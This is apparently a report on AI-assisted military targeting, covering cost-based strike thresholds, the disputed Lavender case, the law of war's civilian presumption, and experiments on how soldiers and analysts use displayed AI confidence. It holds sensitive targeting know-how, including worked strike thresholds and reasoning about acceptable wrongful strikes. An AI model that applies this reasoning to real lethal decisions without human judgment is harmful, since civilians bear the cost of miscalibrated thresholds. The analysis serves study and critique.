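C_miss also depends on what the strike would achieve. Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, argues in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023) that attackers should discount a target's value by the chance that destroying it won't have the desired effect. If destroying the launcher has only a 50% chance of disrupting the enemy's attack, C_miss halves and the threshold rises from 0.95 to about 0.97.

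### One alert, several actions

Each possible action has its own threshold, because each has its own costs. The ratios below are invented, but the order is realistic.

| Action | Cost of acting wrongly, compared with wrongly not acting | Threshold | Alert at 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone to look | One-ninth | 0.10 | Act |
| Move troops out of the launcher's range | One-third | 0.25 | Act, just |
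| Strike | Nineteen times | 0.95 | Don't act |

An operator who dismisses the alert because it is "probably wrong" has applied roughly the threshold for a strike to the decision to send a drone. The opposite error is to treat an alert that justified sending a drone as if it also justified a strike.

The soldier on the trail has the same choice, with a 59 percent probability that the three men are hostile. That is easily high enough to justify taking a closer look or handing the track to a larger aircraft. It would justify a strike only if killing three harmless men were less than 1.4 times as bad as letting three hostile ones go (0.59/0.41).

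### When to look again

A second look is useful only if it could change the decision. The commander won't strike on an alert at 0.27 as it stands, so looking again does little harm beyond using the drone's time and risking that the enemy notices it. The choice is harder when the probability is already above the threshold, say at 0.97, because the vehicle may drive off while the staff check.

Suppose that of 1,000 such vehicles, 970 are launchers and 30 are not. A second sensor, whose errors are independent of the first one's, confirms 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly confirms 2 percent of the others. If it fails to confirm a vehicle, the chance that the vehicle is a launcher falls to 77 percent and the commander holds fire. The table counts each missed launcher as 1 and each wrongful strike as 19, and assumes that the other vehicles do not move.

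| Policy | Launchers missed | Wrongful strikes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike at once | 0 | 30 | 570 |
| Look first, no launchers leave | 97 | 0.6 | 108 |
| Look first, 25% of launchers leave | 315 | 0.6 | 327 |
| Look first, 60% of launchers leave | 621 | 0.6 | 632 |

Looking first is better until slightly more than half of the launchers would escape. This result depends heavily on the figure of nineteen, and also on the starting probability. If that probability is 0.999, even a failed confirmation leaves it at 99 percent, so the commander would strike either way and the second look has no value in this calculation.

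Officers already have a rule of thumb for how long to wait, General Colin Powell's 40/70 rule. As *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) recounts it, a commander needs at least 40 percent of the information but should not wait for more than 70 percent, because by then it may be too late to act. The rule is sensible about delay, but its percentages are shares of the available information, which nobody can measure, and not probabilities that a target is real. An officer who confused the two and struck at a probability of 0.70 would be treating a wrongful strike as only 2.3 times as bad as failing to strike a real target.

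### Two reports from one sensor

The second look in that example helped so much because its errors were independent of the first sensor's. In the problem with 20 launchers among 1,000 vehicles, the detector's 67 alerts covered 18 launchers and 49 other vehicles. A second, independent detector with the same error rates would flag about 16 of those 18 launchers and 2 or 3 of the 49 other vehicles. A vehicle that both detectors flag has an 87 percent chance of being a launcher.

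If the second report is instead the same image forwarded by another headquarters, it will repeat all 49 false alarms, and the probability will stay at 27 percent. Real cases usually fall between this and full independence, as when two different models examine one cloudy photograph. On a screen, six reports from one radar may look like six independent pieces of evidence. Probasco and colleagues warn that a platform can flood the data stream with reports from a single sensor, leading people and computers to give that source too much weight.

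Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, propose having several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem. Only answers on which the systems converged would reach the commander, and a human would step in when they disagreed. Theproposal is modeled on artillery practice, in which a gun fires only when two separately calculated sets of firing data match. Two crews who calculate separately will catch each other's arithmetic errors, but if both start from the same wrong grid reference, they will agree on the wrong place. Systems from three companies could likewise give the same wrong answer if they all relied on an outdated database entry like the one for the Minab school. Operators should therefore check what each report is based on before counting how many agree.

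### A thousand nominations

At the pace Army leaders want, a headquarters would decide on 1,000 nominated targets in an hour. If the nominations have a calibrated average probability of 0.90 to be correct, about 100 will be wrong on average. If each one is at 0.90 and the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between 81 and 119. Errors with a common cause, such as one bad map, come in clusters, so the number could be far higher or lower.

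The average also doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose half of the 1,000 nominations have a probability of 0.99 and half have 0.81. The list still averages 0.90 and contains about 100 errors, but 95 of them are in the weaker half. A commander who applies a threshold of 0.95 to each nomination gives up 405 real targets to avoid those 95 wrongful strikes. If a wrongful strike is nineteen times as bad as a missed target, that is clearly right, because 95 wrongful strikes are as bad as 1,805 missed targets. A commander who applied the threshold to the average would have rejected the whole list, including 495 real targets at 0.99, and one who accepted an average of 0.90 would have struck all 1,000.

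Before approving a list of targets, a commander needs to know the expected number of errors and the lowest probability on the list. A screen that shows one target at a time doesn't display either figure.

### Thresholds that commanders have set

Armed forces seldom publish a numerical standard for certainty. Schmitt's examples of official standards are all phrases: "reasonable certainty" on a card of rules for American troops in Iraq, "near certainty" for US counterterrorism strikes, and "substantial doubt" in the British manual. Two commanders could apply the same phrase quite differently.

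At a 2019 conference covered in Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, US Brigadier General Ross Coffman asked for a "confidence factor" with anything a machine tells a soldier. He wanted machines to be at least as reliable as people, and noted that human gunners scanning through a sight detect only 80 to 85 percent of what is there. At the same event, Brigadier General David Kumashiro suggested that commanders might convey their intent partly by adjusting the parameters of everyone's AI advisers.

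*AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) similarly advises commanders to set the time, place and context in which a unit may use a system, and to prepare the unit to change the software's settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. Under the threshold rule, changing the settings is justified when one of the costs has changed, for example because missiles are about to hit a city, but not when targets are scarce, since a shortage changes neither cost.

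### Lavender

The most detailed account of a numerical threshold in war concerns software called Lavender, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes it. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war in Gaza. They said the software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. By their account, about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand and found 90 percent correct, and the army then approved its sweeping use. A senior officer, identified as B., reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. When no one was left above the required rating, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

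The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports many of the same claims, but it is based on the same six interviews, which the journalist Yuval Abraham shared before publication. The two articles are therefore not independent evidence.

The IDF (2024) says it is completely false that these tools select targets autonomously. In its account, last updated in October 2026, the IDF describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and says a person's presence in it can never be the sole basis for an attack. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine each case, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides on the strike. In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system to predict whether a person is a terrorist.

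Much of the IDF's account could be true alongside the officers', since the IDF mostly describes what its rules require and the officers describe what they did under pressure. The IDF's denial of any prediction is harder to reconcile with other evidence. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military AI centre described rating people by their similarity to known militants and setting a threshold. The lecturer also stressed that people make the final decisions. The system described in the lecture was first used in 2021 and may or may not have been Lavender. Outsiders can't determine how much the ratings influenced decisions without records of what analysts checked.

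If the officers are right, their figures don't support the confidence the army placed in them. A sample of several hundred is large enough to measure accuracy to within three or four percentage points, but only for the list it came from. Lowering the threshold adds people whom the software rated less likely to be militants. Suppose a list of 10,000 names is 90 percent right, and a lower threshold adds 5,000 names of which 60 percent are right. The number of errors rises from 1,000 to 3,000, but anyone who applied the original 90 percent figure to the longer list would expect 1,500.

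The reported totals raise the same doubt. Lavender marked up to 37,000 people, according to four of the officers. If 90 percent were militants, the list included up to 33,300 of them, more than the pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members that the Guardian cites for Hamas's military wing. The difference might be members of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, which the list also covered, or it might come from a looser definition of "operative", since B. recalled periods when the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers.

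The threshold rule also conflicts with the reasoning the officers described. One defended spending an analyst's time on verification only for senior commanders. But missing a junior militant matters less than missing a senior one, so if mistakenly killing a civilian is equally harmful in both cases, the rule requires a higher probability for the junior target.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

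The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions binds more than 170 states, though not the United States. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires them to treat that person as one, and Article 52 sets a similar presumption for places such as houses and schools.

Since a revision in July 2023, the US Defense Department's Law of War Manual has required American commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Manual previously denied that any such presumption existed. Commanders may still attack with some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target. In *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, published by Articles of War, Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts object to the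 word "presumption" and point to a footnote in which the Manual warns against applying courtroom rules of evidence to combat.

How much doubt is too much depends on what is reasonable in the circumstances. Schmitt cites Red Cross guidance that this turns on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to the attacker's own forces or to civilians.

The duty to verify can require a second look even when the calculation gives it no value, as it did at 0.999. If a drone is already overhead and the vehicle is not leaving, checking is feasible, and a commander would struggle to justify skipping it.

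### Whether a number can express the duty

Many military lawyers reject a single certainty threshold for attacks. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) argue in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* that such a threshold neither matches how forces choose targets nor balances humanity against military necessity. In Schmitt's view, an attacker may tolerate more doubt when the target is more valuable. Robert Lawless, also at West Point, writes in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption's Durability* that a squad leader in a fast firefight may act on fairly thin evidence, while a force that has watched a senior militant from the air, at little risk to itself, needs much more. The US Manual also rejects any "fixed standard of evidence or proof".

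The threshold varies with the situation, so the rule avoids these good objections to using one number everywhere. If a launcher is about to fire on a town and missing it becomes four times as harmful, the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.83 (19/23), in line with Schmitt's principle.

The rule sets no lower limit on the threshold. A commander who considers a miss as bad as a wrongful strike gets a threshold of 0.5, and one who considers a miss worse gets a lower threshold and may attack people who are probably civilians. Allowing that would make the legal presumption of civilian status meaningless. In 2016 Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman proposed that the presumption should hold, at a minimum, whenever most of the evidence points to civilian status or the officer isn't "fairly confident" that the target is lawful. Lawless sees the same danger in the legal standard itself, which might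 become so permissive in intense combat that little of the presumption is left.

Another problem is that a base rate alone can put a man above the 0.95 threshold. This happens if 96 percent of the men in a trench system are enemy soldiers and the staff know only that he is there. His presence in the trench may well count as information that he is a combatant. It is much less clear that a statistic about his age group or phone habits should count, however high the percentage.

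By contrast, *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) accepts that the law sets no fixed number but argues that a calibrated confidence statement is the best way to apply the law's standard to images and intercepts that might be fake. In practice, an inspector can check a number against results more easily than "reasonable certainty", which is consistent with almost any record. If a unit claims 95 percent confidence and 20 of its last 100 targets were wrong, the inspector can see that something needs fixing.

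Commanders can also use test figures to work out which precautions would help. In Articles of War's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, imagines a drone that hunts armoured vehicles on its own. It identifies them with 99 percent accuracy, but that figure does not reflect its tendency to mistake one school bus in ten for a target. Trumbull would reduce the risk without changing the classifier by flying the drone at night, when the buses are empty, and keeping it 500 feet away from schools, where they park. If a daytime mission would pass 20 buses, the drone would attack two of them on average. If only one night mission in ten encountered a bus, the drone would attack one in every hundred missions on average, probably with no children aboard.

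A probability score is probably most defensible as a minimum. Staff may not nominate a target that scores below it, and a person still has to ask what the score leaves out for any target above it. The danger is that staff will treat a score above the minimum as permission to strike. Two of the officers who described Lavender said the army also set a limit in advance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a strike on a junior militant. The IDF denies this. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, told the Guardian that nobody can set a tolerable number of civilian deaths for a whole category of targets and call every strike within that limit proportionate.

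Someone will have to choose a number for more autonomous systems, whatever lawyers prefer, because software can't apply "reasonable certainty" until a person turns it into a setting. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine that foresees AI initiating actions while humans monitor. The Pentagon replied that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

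## What happens when operators are shown the AI's confidence

The threshold rule depends on people taking a displayed probability roughly at face value and acting on it. For more than twenty years, researchers have tested whether people do this, at first with simple detectors whose error rates the researchers could set exactly. In most of these experiments, information about reliability changed how readily people followed the aid, but it much less often made them better at telling a target from a non-target.

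### A rifle-mounted aid that recognises only friends

One group of experiments simulated an aid for infantry. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, describes the device. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose transponder isn't working.

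A soldier who sees "unknown" needs to know how often it means an enemy. Suppose a patrol meets 50 friendly soldiers and 50 enemies. If 40 of the friendly soldiers' transponders work, 60 people come up as unknown, and 50 of them, or 83 percent, are enemies. If only 25 transponders work, 75 people come up as unknown and 67 percent are enemies. The signal on the rifle looks the same in both cases, but the second calls for more caution before firing.

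Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how often the aid's "unknown" response means a real target. Participants used the aid to distinguish friend from foe in a simulation. According to *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019), only half of them were given this figure. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability themselves, and that those who were told the true figure trusted and relied on the aid more appropriately.

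To define "appropriately", the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's skill from that person's caution. Both come from the share of enemies the person shoots (the hit rate) and the share of friends (the false-alarm rate):

sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias = −0.5 × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Someone who shoots 84 percent of enemies and 16 percent of friends has a sensitivity of 2 and a bias of 0. Someone who shoots 50 percent of enemies and 2 percent of friends has about the same sensitivity but a bias of 1. The second person tells enemies from friends about equally well but is more reluctant to shoot. Researchers can calculate the best bias from the share of enemies and how harmful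 each kind of mistake is, then see whether a participant follows "unknown" too readily or not readily enough.

In a follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) built the reliability figure into the display. Some participants saw it as a pie chart and others as a mesh that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell. They also varied whether the figure was part of the friend-or-unknown signal or separate from it. Bryant reports that the mesh improved sensitivity and the combined display led to more appropriate reliance, while Du and colleagues report both benefits for both features. In both accounts, participants did best with a signal that showed identity and reliability together and required no arithmetic.

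In a separate experiment in the Canadian project, changing how the aid was switched on and what form its signal took affected participants' trust, but mostly not their reliance. Operators might therefore trust a real device more or less than the simulated one if it looks or feels different.

### Telling people which way an aid errs

Two detectors can be equally accurate overall but make opposite kinds of mistake. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested whether it helps to know which kind of mistake to expect. They asked 70 people from a Canadian university community, mostly young and none trained as sonar operators, to find mines in sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine. In some rounds, software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

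The software had two settings, each right on 83 of 100 images. The cautious setting found 39 of the 50 mines and gave 6 false alarms on the 50 empty images. The eager setting found 45 mines and gave 12 false alarms. Before each round with the software, half of the participants heard which setting their commander had chosen and what false-alarm rate to expect. The others heard only that the software was imperfect and that its false-alarm rate could change.

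Participants who didn't know the software's setting reported mines more readily when the software was set to do the same (a bias of 1.01, against 1.12 when it was set to report them less readily), although mines were no more common. Those who knew the setting had nearly the same bias in both cases (1.09 against 1.12). They also trusted the software more, but they were no better at telling mines from rocks.

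It isn't clear that the extra trust helped participants. They were right on 81 percent of images with the cautious setting and 82 percent with the eager one. In their second round without the software, after some practice, they were right on 84 percent. Sensitivity with the eager setting was significantly worse than in that unaided round. The briefing stopped participants from copying the software's bias, but the software still wasn't worth following because it was no better than they were. Knocton and colleagues caution that trained sonar operators would catch more of the software's errors than these novices did.

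Such figures are also easy to misstate. The briefing told participants in the eager condition to expect a false alarm on 24 percent of trials, but that was the rate among empty images. Only 12 percent of all trials had a false alarm. Instructors can avoid this mistake by using counts, such as "12 false alarms for every 50 empty images".

A related Canadian experiment also found that uncertainty changed people's caution but not their skill, though participants saw no confidence figure. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments* (Bryant and Smith, 2009), they played infantry soldiers while the researchers varied how friends and enemies looked and behaved. When friendly soldiers became harder to recognise, participants grew much more reluctant to shoot, but their ability to tell friend from enemy stayed the same.

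### How often alerts are right and how often targets are caught

Du and colleagues collected studies of reliability information, which had produced conflicting results by 2019. In one experiment, people supervised four drones that labelled targets as enemy or friendly, and used better strategies when they knew what share of the labels were correct. In another, people did three tasks at once while automation monitored gauges for faults. They learned that it would catch either "slightly under 100%" or "slightly above 50%" of faults, but there was no sign that this improved their trust or performance.

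Du and colleagues suspected that the results differed partly because the percentages meant different things. The launcher detector from the counting lesson flags 90 percent of launchers (its hit rate), but only 27 percent of its alerts are real (its positive predictive value). An operator deciding what to do about an alert needs the positive predictive value. The negative predictive value is the chance that no launcher is present when the detector gives no alert.

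To compare these figures directly, the researchers had 60 students steer a simulated swarm of drones with a joystick while looking for a person in the drones' photographs. The students could see only one task at a time, so they lost steering time whenever they checked the photographs. A detector either sounded a "Danger" alert or stayed silent. Each student first learned what one kind of figure meant and practised calculating it from an example until they got it right. The figure then stayed on the screen. The table shows the results for the less reliable of two detectors.

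| Kind of figure | What students saw | Silences they accepted without checking | Average score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 84% | 10.97 |
| Overall accuracy | 74% of all outputs are right | 47% | 10.58 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | The detector flags 87% of threats and stays silent in 69% of safe cases | 38% | 9.93 |

Across both detectors, students shown predictive values or overall accuracy scored significantly higher than those shown hit and correct-rejection rates. They were no more accurate at finding threats. They scored higher because they made fewer needless checks and so steered better. In a headquarters, the equivalent gain would be time for other work.

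The figures made no significant difference to how students handled alerts. Most still looked at the photographs before reporting a threat flagged by the less reliable detector, whichever figure they had. Some said that steering was boring and they preferred to check, so reliance can depend on factors unrelated to the AI.

A student can't know which 8 percent of silences hide a threat, so if all silences look alike, the threshold rule recommends checking either all of them or none. It doesn't follow from 92 percent of silences being right that 92 percent is the ideal share to accept, although Du and colleagues also treat it as the ideal. The scores are better evidence than the closeness of 84 to 92.

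The hit-rate group was also at a disadvantage because nobody told the students that threats appeared in 30 percent of trials. Without that base rate, they could not convert their figures into predictive values. People who know the base rate and have practised the double tree might do better.

Predictive values change with the base rate, as with the launcher detector, so a manufacturer can't print one figure in the manual for every theatre. The unit or its software has to recalculate the figure from local results.

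Even the right kind of figure doesn't always help. Du and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which rings around simulated sonar contacts showed how likely each was to be a target. The rings did not seem to make people better at telling targets from noise.

### A figure for the system and a figure for each case

Operators can't tell which outputs to doubt from overall accuracy alone. An aviation experiment gave early evidence that showing them an updated confidence figure works better. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the network was overall, while the others saw its confidence updated throughout the flight.

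Pilots who saw the updated figure had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. This is one of the few experiments in which a confidence display improved the outcome itself. That may be because the pilots could act on the figure straight away and see from the aircraft's behaviour whether they had been right, which an imagery analyst may never find out.

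*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage for case-by-case figures on a very different task. In this study, funded by the US Army, 272 people recruited online used facts such as age, education and job to judge whether a Californian earned more than $80,000 a year. All but one group had help from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Everyone judged ten practice cases and then 40 that counted towards a bonus, and saw after each one whether they had been right.

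| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer, after a briefing that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. The gain was small, less than two extra correct answers in 40, but it supports the pilots' result with a newer model and members of the public.

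The last group's figure shows users where a model is strong or weak. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to sort cases by how often the first one got them wrong. For a given person, the screen might show that the model is 80 percent accurate overall and 82.5 percent accurate for similar people. The idea suits military use because a figure such as "right on 40 percent of vehicles in snow" also gives the operator a reason for doubt. However, the second model was only 66 percent accurate at predicting the first one's mistakes. Behzad and colleagues suggest that its figures calibrated trust slightly better than confidence scores did, but the differences between those two groups were not statistically significant.

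Telling people an AI's overall accuracy can also fail to change their minds. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions, then saw an AI's answers and finally its explanations. They knew the AI's past accuracy was about 76 percent, but after seeing its answers they were right only 49.8 percent of the time, and the explanations didn't help. If the AI was as accurate on these questions as on earlier ones, they would have done much better by copying it. With each extra point of confidence in their first answer, the odds that they switched to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42 percent.

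*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several kinds of decision support and also found that showing confidence levels helped: people followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Detailed explanations had no such immediate effect. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews earlier studies with less favourable results. In one, confidence scores had little effect on trust, while stated accuracy and the accuracy people observed had more. In another, confidence scores helped people calibrate their trust but weren't enough to improve the decisions they made with the AI. These findings can all be true, since a score may affect what people do with one answer without changing their opinion of the system.

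### Bars, dots and labels on a soldier's display

The US Army has tested marks that show uncertainty on soldiers. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed the results of 29. Each soldier wore a virtual-reality headset and watched a figure walk towards them down an urban corridor, starting 50 or 75 metres away. They had to decide whether the figure was friendly or enemy from its camouflage pattern, which was sometimes a blend of the two sides' patterns, and also watch nearby windows for a civilian.

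In one block of trials, the display showed only a box around the figure. In the other two, it added the software's estimate of the threat, as a bar or a row of ten dots. An estimate of 75 percent filled three quarters of the bar or, after rounding, eight of the dots. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. The researchers expected the dots to work best, because people often understand counts better than percentages.

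Neither version changed the overall error rate much. Soldiers were wrong about 40 percent of the time for figures that started far away and 30 percent for those that started near, and they were close to guessing when the camouflage was almost an even blend. When the camouflage was unmixed, soldiers with only the box were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, so their "enemy" calls were more reliable than their "friendly" calls. Adding the marks removed this caution for far figures.

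Gardony and colleagues interpret the change as greater trust in the software when a target is hard to see. With the box alone, about 18 percent of "enemy" calls on these far figures were wrong, compared with about 33 percent with the dots. The error rate for "friendly" calls barely improved, from 38 to 37 percent. The estimates are rough and their ranges overlap, but they suggest that soldiers gave up a useful habit for little benefit. The software was also least accurate at long range, where the soldiers relied on it most.

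*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* (2025) tested two ways to show on a commander's map how sure target-recognition software was of each target's identity. One used a permanent label, and the other used a dot that showed the probabilities only when the user hovered over it. Users understood the situation better with the labels than with the dots, because the labels ensured that they saw all the relevant probabilities. The study had a small sample and compared only two designs, but its finding fits the earlier success of the combined display in the rifle experiments. A crowded map would limit how many labels a designer can show, so the obvious compromise is to label only the targets awaiting a decision.

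People may also see information but not use it in their decision. *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices*, from the Australian Army's research centre, put participants in realistic simulations where they had to decide whether to shoot. It questions the usual assumption that people will always consider an AI's information. If they sometimes don't, a better-looking confidence bar won't influence someone who has already decided.

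### Reliability that changes faster than trust

In the combat-identification and mine-detection experiments, reliability stayed constant for a whole round. In the field it might change when a cloud passes or the enemy starts jamming. *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper by Marusich, Files and colleagues from the US Army's research laboratory, argues that people are badly prepared for this. Research shows that people's trust in a system at one moment strongly predicts their trust at the next. Failures affect trust more than successes do, and with a steady system each new result affects it less. Trust can therefore stay high for some time after reliability has dropped.

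A simple model shows how long the delay might be. Suppose an analyst believes that a detector is right 90 percent of the time and moves that estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. Fog then reduces the detector's accuracy to 50 percent. After seven results, the analyst's estimate will have fallen to about 69 percent on average. This assumes the analyst learns immediately whether each detection was right. If the answers come the next day, the estimate won't change while the fog lasts.

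A confidence figure that drops as soon as the fog arrives could remove the delay, as it seems to have done for the pilots. Marusich and colleagues point out that this requires an accurate figure and people who can use it, both of which they consider open problems. They also want displays to show where uncertainty comes from, such as whether a report is incomplete, inconsistent or corrupt. An operator might ask for a missing report but discard a corrupt one, and can't tell from a single score which problem they have.

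The paper also cites work in which a warning helped people who were relying on a system too much or too little. Such a warning can take up less of an operator's attention because it appears only when something seems wrong. But software can detect that an operator is relying on it too much only if it has a good estimate of its own reliability. If it fails to detect that the fog has made it less reliable, it won't give the warning.

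### When the displayed confidence is wrong

The income experiment directly tested misleading confidence. The AI was wrong on 8 of the 40 scored cases, with suitably low confidence on four and misleadingly high confidence on the other four. People who saw the AI's confidence as well as its answers were less likely to follow the low-confidence errors, and more likely to follow the high-confidence ones, than people who saw only its answers. The same was true of people who saw its accuracy on similar cases. A confidence display therefore helps when the score is a good guide but does harm when it is misleading. If more of the errors had come with misleading scores, the small gain in accuracy could have become a loss.

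In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an earlier icing experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 approaches each. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. Accurate information from either display helped, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those without an aid, especially with the command display. A pilot who reads a description still has to choose a response, and may notice while choosing that the description doesn't fit. By the same reasoning, a box marked "launcher, 0.95" is probably safer than one marked "strike", even if both come from the same score.

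An AI's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. Whether this is harmful depends on where they start. For example, an analyst might be right 70 percent of the time but feel 80 percent sure. If an AI that always displays 95 percent raises the analyst's confidence to 88 percent, the gap between confidence and accuracy grows from 10 points to 18. An AI displaying 70 percent would have reduced the gap. Even if the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated for its own answers, it may be wrong for the analyst's.

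This may help to explain an odd result in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (November 2026). In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, watched a neural network with 94 percent accuracy do the task, and then tried again without it. Their calibration improved only if they had seen the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate network. Novices who pick up an expert's confidence will be overconfident, so an expert that understates its confidence may be a better model for them. That explanation is a guess, but a school might apply the result by showing trainees cautious figures while they learn to judge images for themselves, provided that it tells them so and switches to accurate figures before they use the system in operations.

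*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* describes a study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI looked more confident than it really was. This is plausible if they would otherwise have ignored good advice, like the people who stayed near 50 percent with a supposedly 76 percent accurate AI. Exaggerating confidence would still be a bad policy for targeting, because it also makes the AI's mistakes more persuasive, and a commander who has set a threshold of 0.95 needs outputs scored 0.95 to be correct about 95 percent of the time.

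### Uncertainty marks in a language model's answer

A language model's answer can contain a dozen claims, some much less certain than others, and a single confidence score for the whole answer doesn't show which ones are doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps by giving 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model. Half of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for each answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a score for each step, and a fourth saw the individual words shaded according to their token probabilities. Everyone could open the links in the answer or search the web.

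Word-level shading raised the rate at which people agreed with the model to 73 percent, from 67 percent without any marks. The diagram made people check less. They opened links on 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without marks, and searched the web on 25 percent, compared with 34 percent. The single score had neither effect, but both it and the diagram made people less sure of their own answers. None of the marks improved accuracy, which was between 62 and 66 percent in every group.

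The diagram helped people somewhat in deciding when to search the web. Those who saw it searched on 34 percent of the questions the model got wrong and 16 percent of those it got right, while the group without marks showed no reliable difference. But the diagram group also searched less overall, and they didn't get more answers right.

The study shows that detailed uncertainty marks can make an answer look as if someone has already checked it. It doesn't show that such marks would fail if the scores were good, because the researchers used the model's uncertainty scores unchanged, including high confidence in wrong answers, as users would meet them in practice. For an intelligence summary, the most worrying result is that users opened fewer links. If the mistake is in an old database entry, as in the Minab strike, an analyst has to open the source to find it, and a score for each step of the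 model's reasoning won't reveal it.

### When a display is enough and when people need instruction

Most of these experiments gave people more than a display. Du and colleagues made every student calculate the figure correctly before starting, and Behzad and colleagues gave people ten practice cases and the correct answer after every decision. A unit that installs a similar display without any introduction shouldn't expect the same benefit.

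A display can probably give operators most of the help they need to interpret the AI's confidence if its figure is calibrated for current conditions, applies to the case at hand and bears directly on the operator's next action. The updated icing display and the combined signal in the rifle experiments come closest to meeting these conditions. Designers can partly meet them by showing how often alerts are right instead of how often the detector catches targets, and by keeping that figure visible without a click.

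A short briefing may be enough to stop operators from copying a detector's bias towards false alarms or misses. The mine hunters stopped copying it after hearing only a few sentences. But the briefing has to say which group each percentage describes, and someone has to repeat it whenever the setting changes.

Operators need fuller instruction when they have to supply information the screen leaves out. They may see a hit rate without a base rate, a score from a test in another climate, or a language model's summary that nobody has checked against the original document. They also need it when they are sure of their own opinion, because people who felt sure often ignored an AI that was probably more accurate than they were. For that problem, practice in judging their own accuracy, like the quiz exercises for intelligence analysts, is more promising than another confidence bar on the screen,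 although none of these experiments tried the two together.

If the scores themselves are overconfident, the developer should correct them before anyone designs a lesson.

Experience also matters. The pilots who benefited from the changing confidence score were instructors, who could compare it with what they knew about flying. A new operator has much less to compare it with, and may need to see the system fail in training before a high or low score means much.

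## Designing exercises that expose trainees to confidence and error

A trainee who practises with a good detector mostly sees it succeed, and is poorly prepared for cases when it is wrong despite reporting high confidence. Instructors can include such cases in an exercise by using contacts whose true identity they know. The designer has to decide which errors to include and how trainees will find out about them.

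### Why 30 clean trials prove little

If an AI is wrong with probability p and its errors are independent, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. A common upper limit for p is the error rate that would produce such a clean run only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 clean trials, the error rate could still be about 10 percent. An AI with a 5 percent error rate would get through 30 trials without a mistake more than one time in five. Lowering that 10 percent figure to 1 percent takes about 300 clean trials, or six hours at 72 seconds each.

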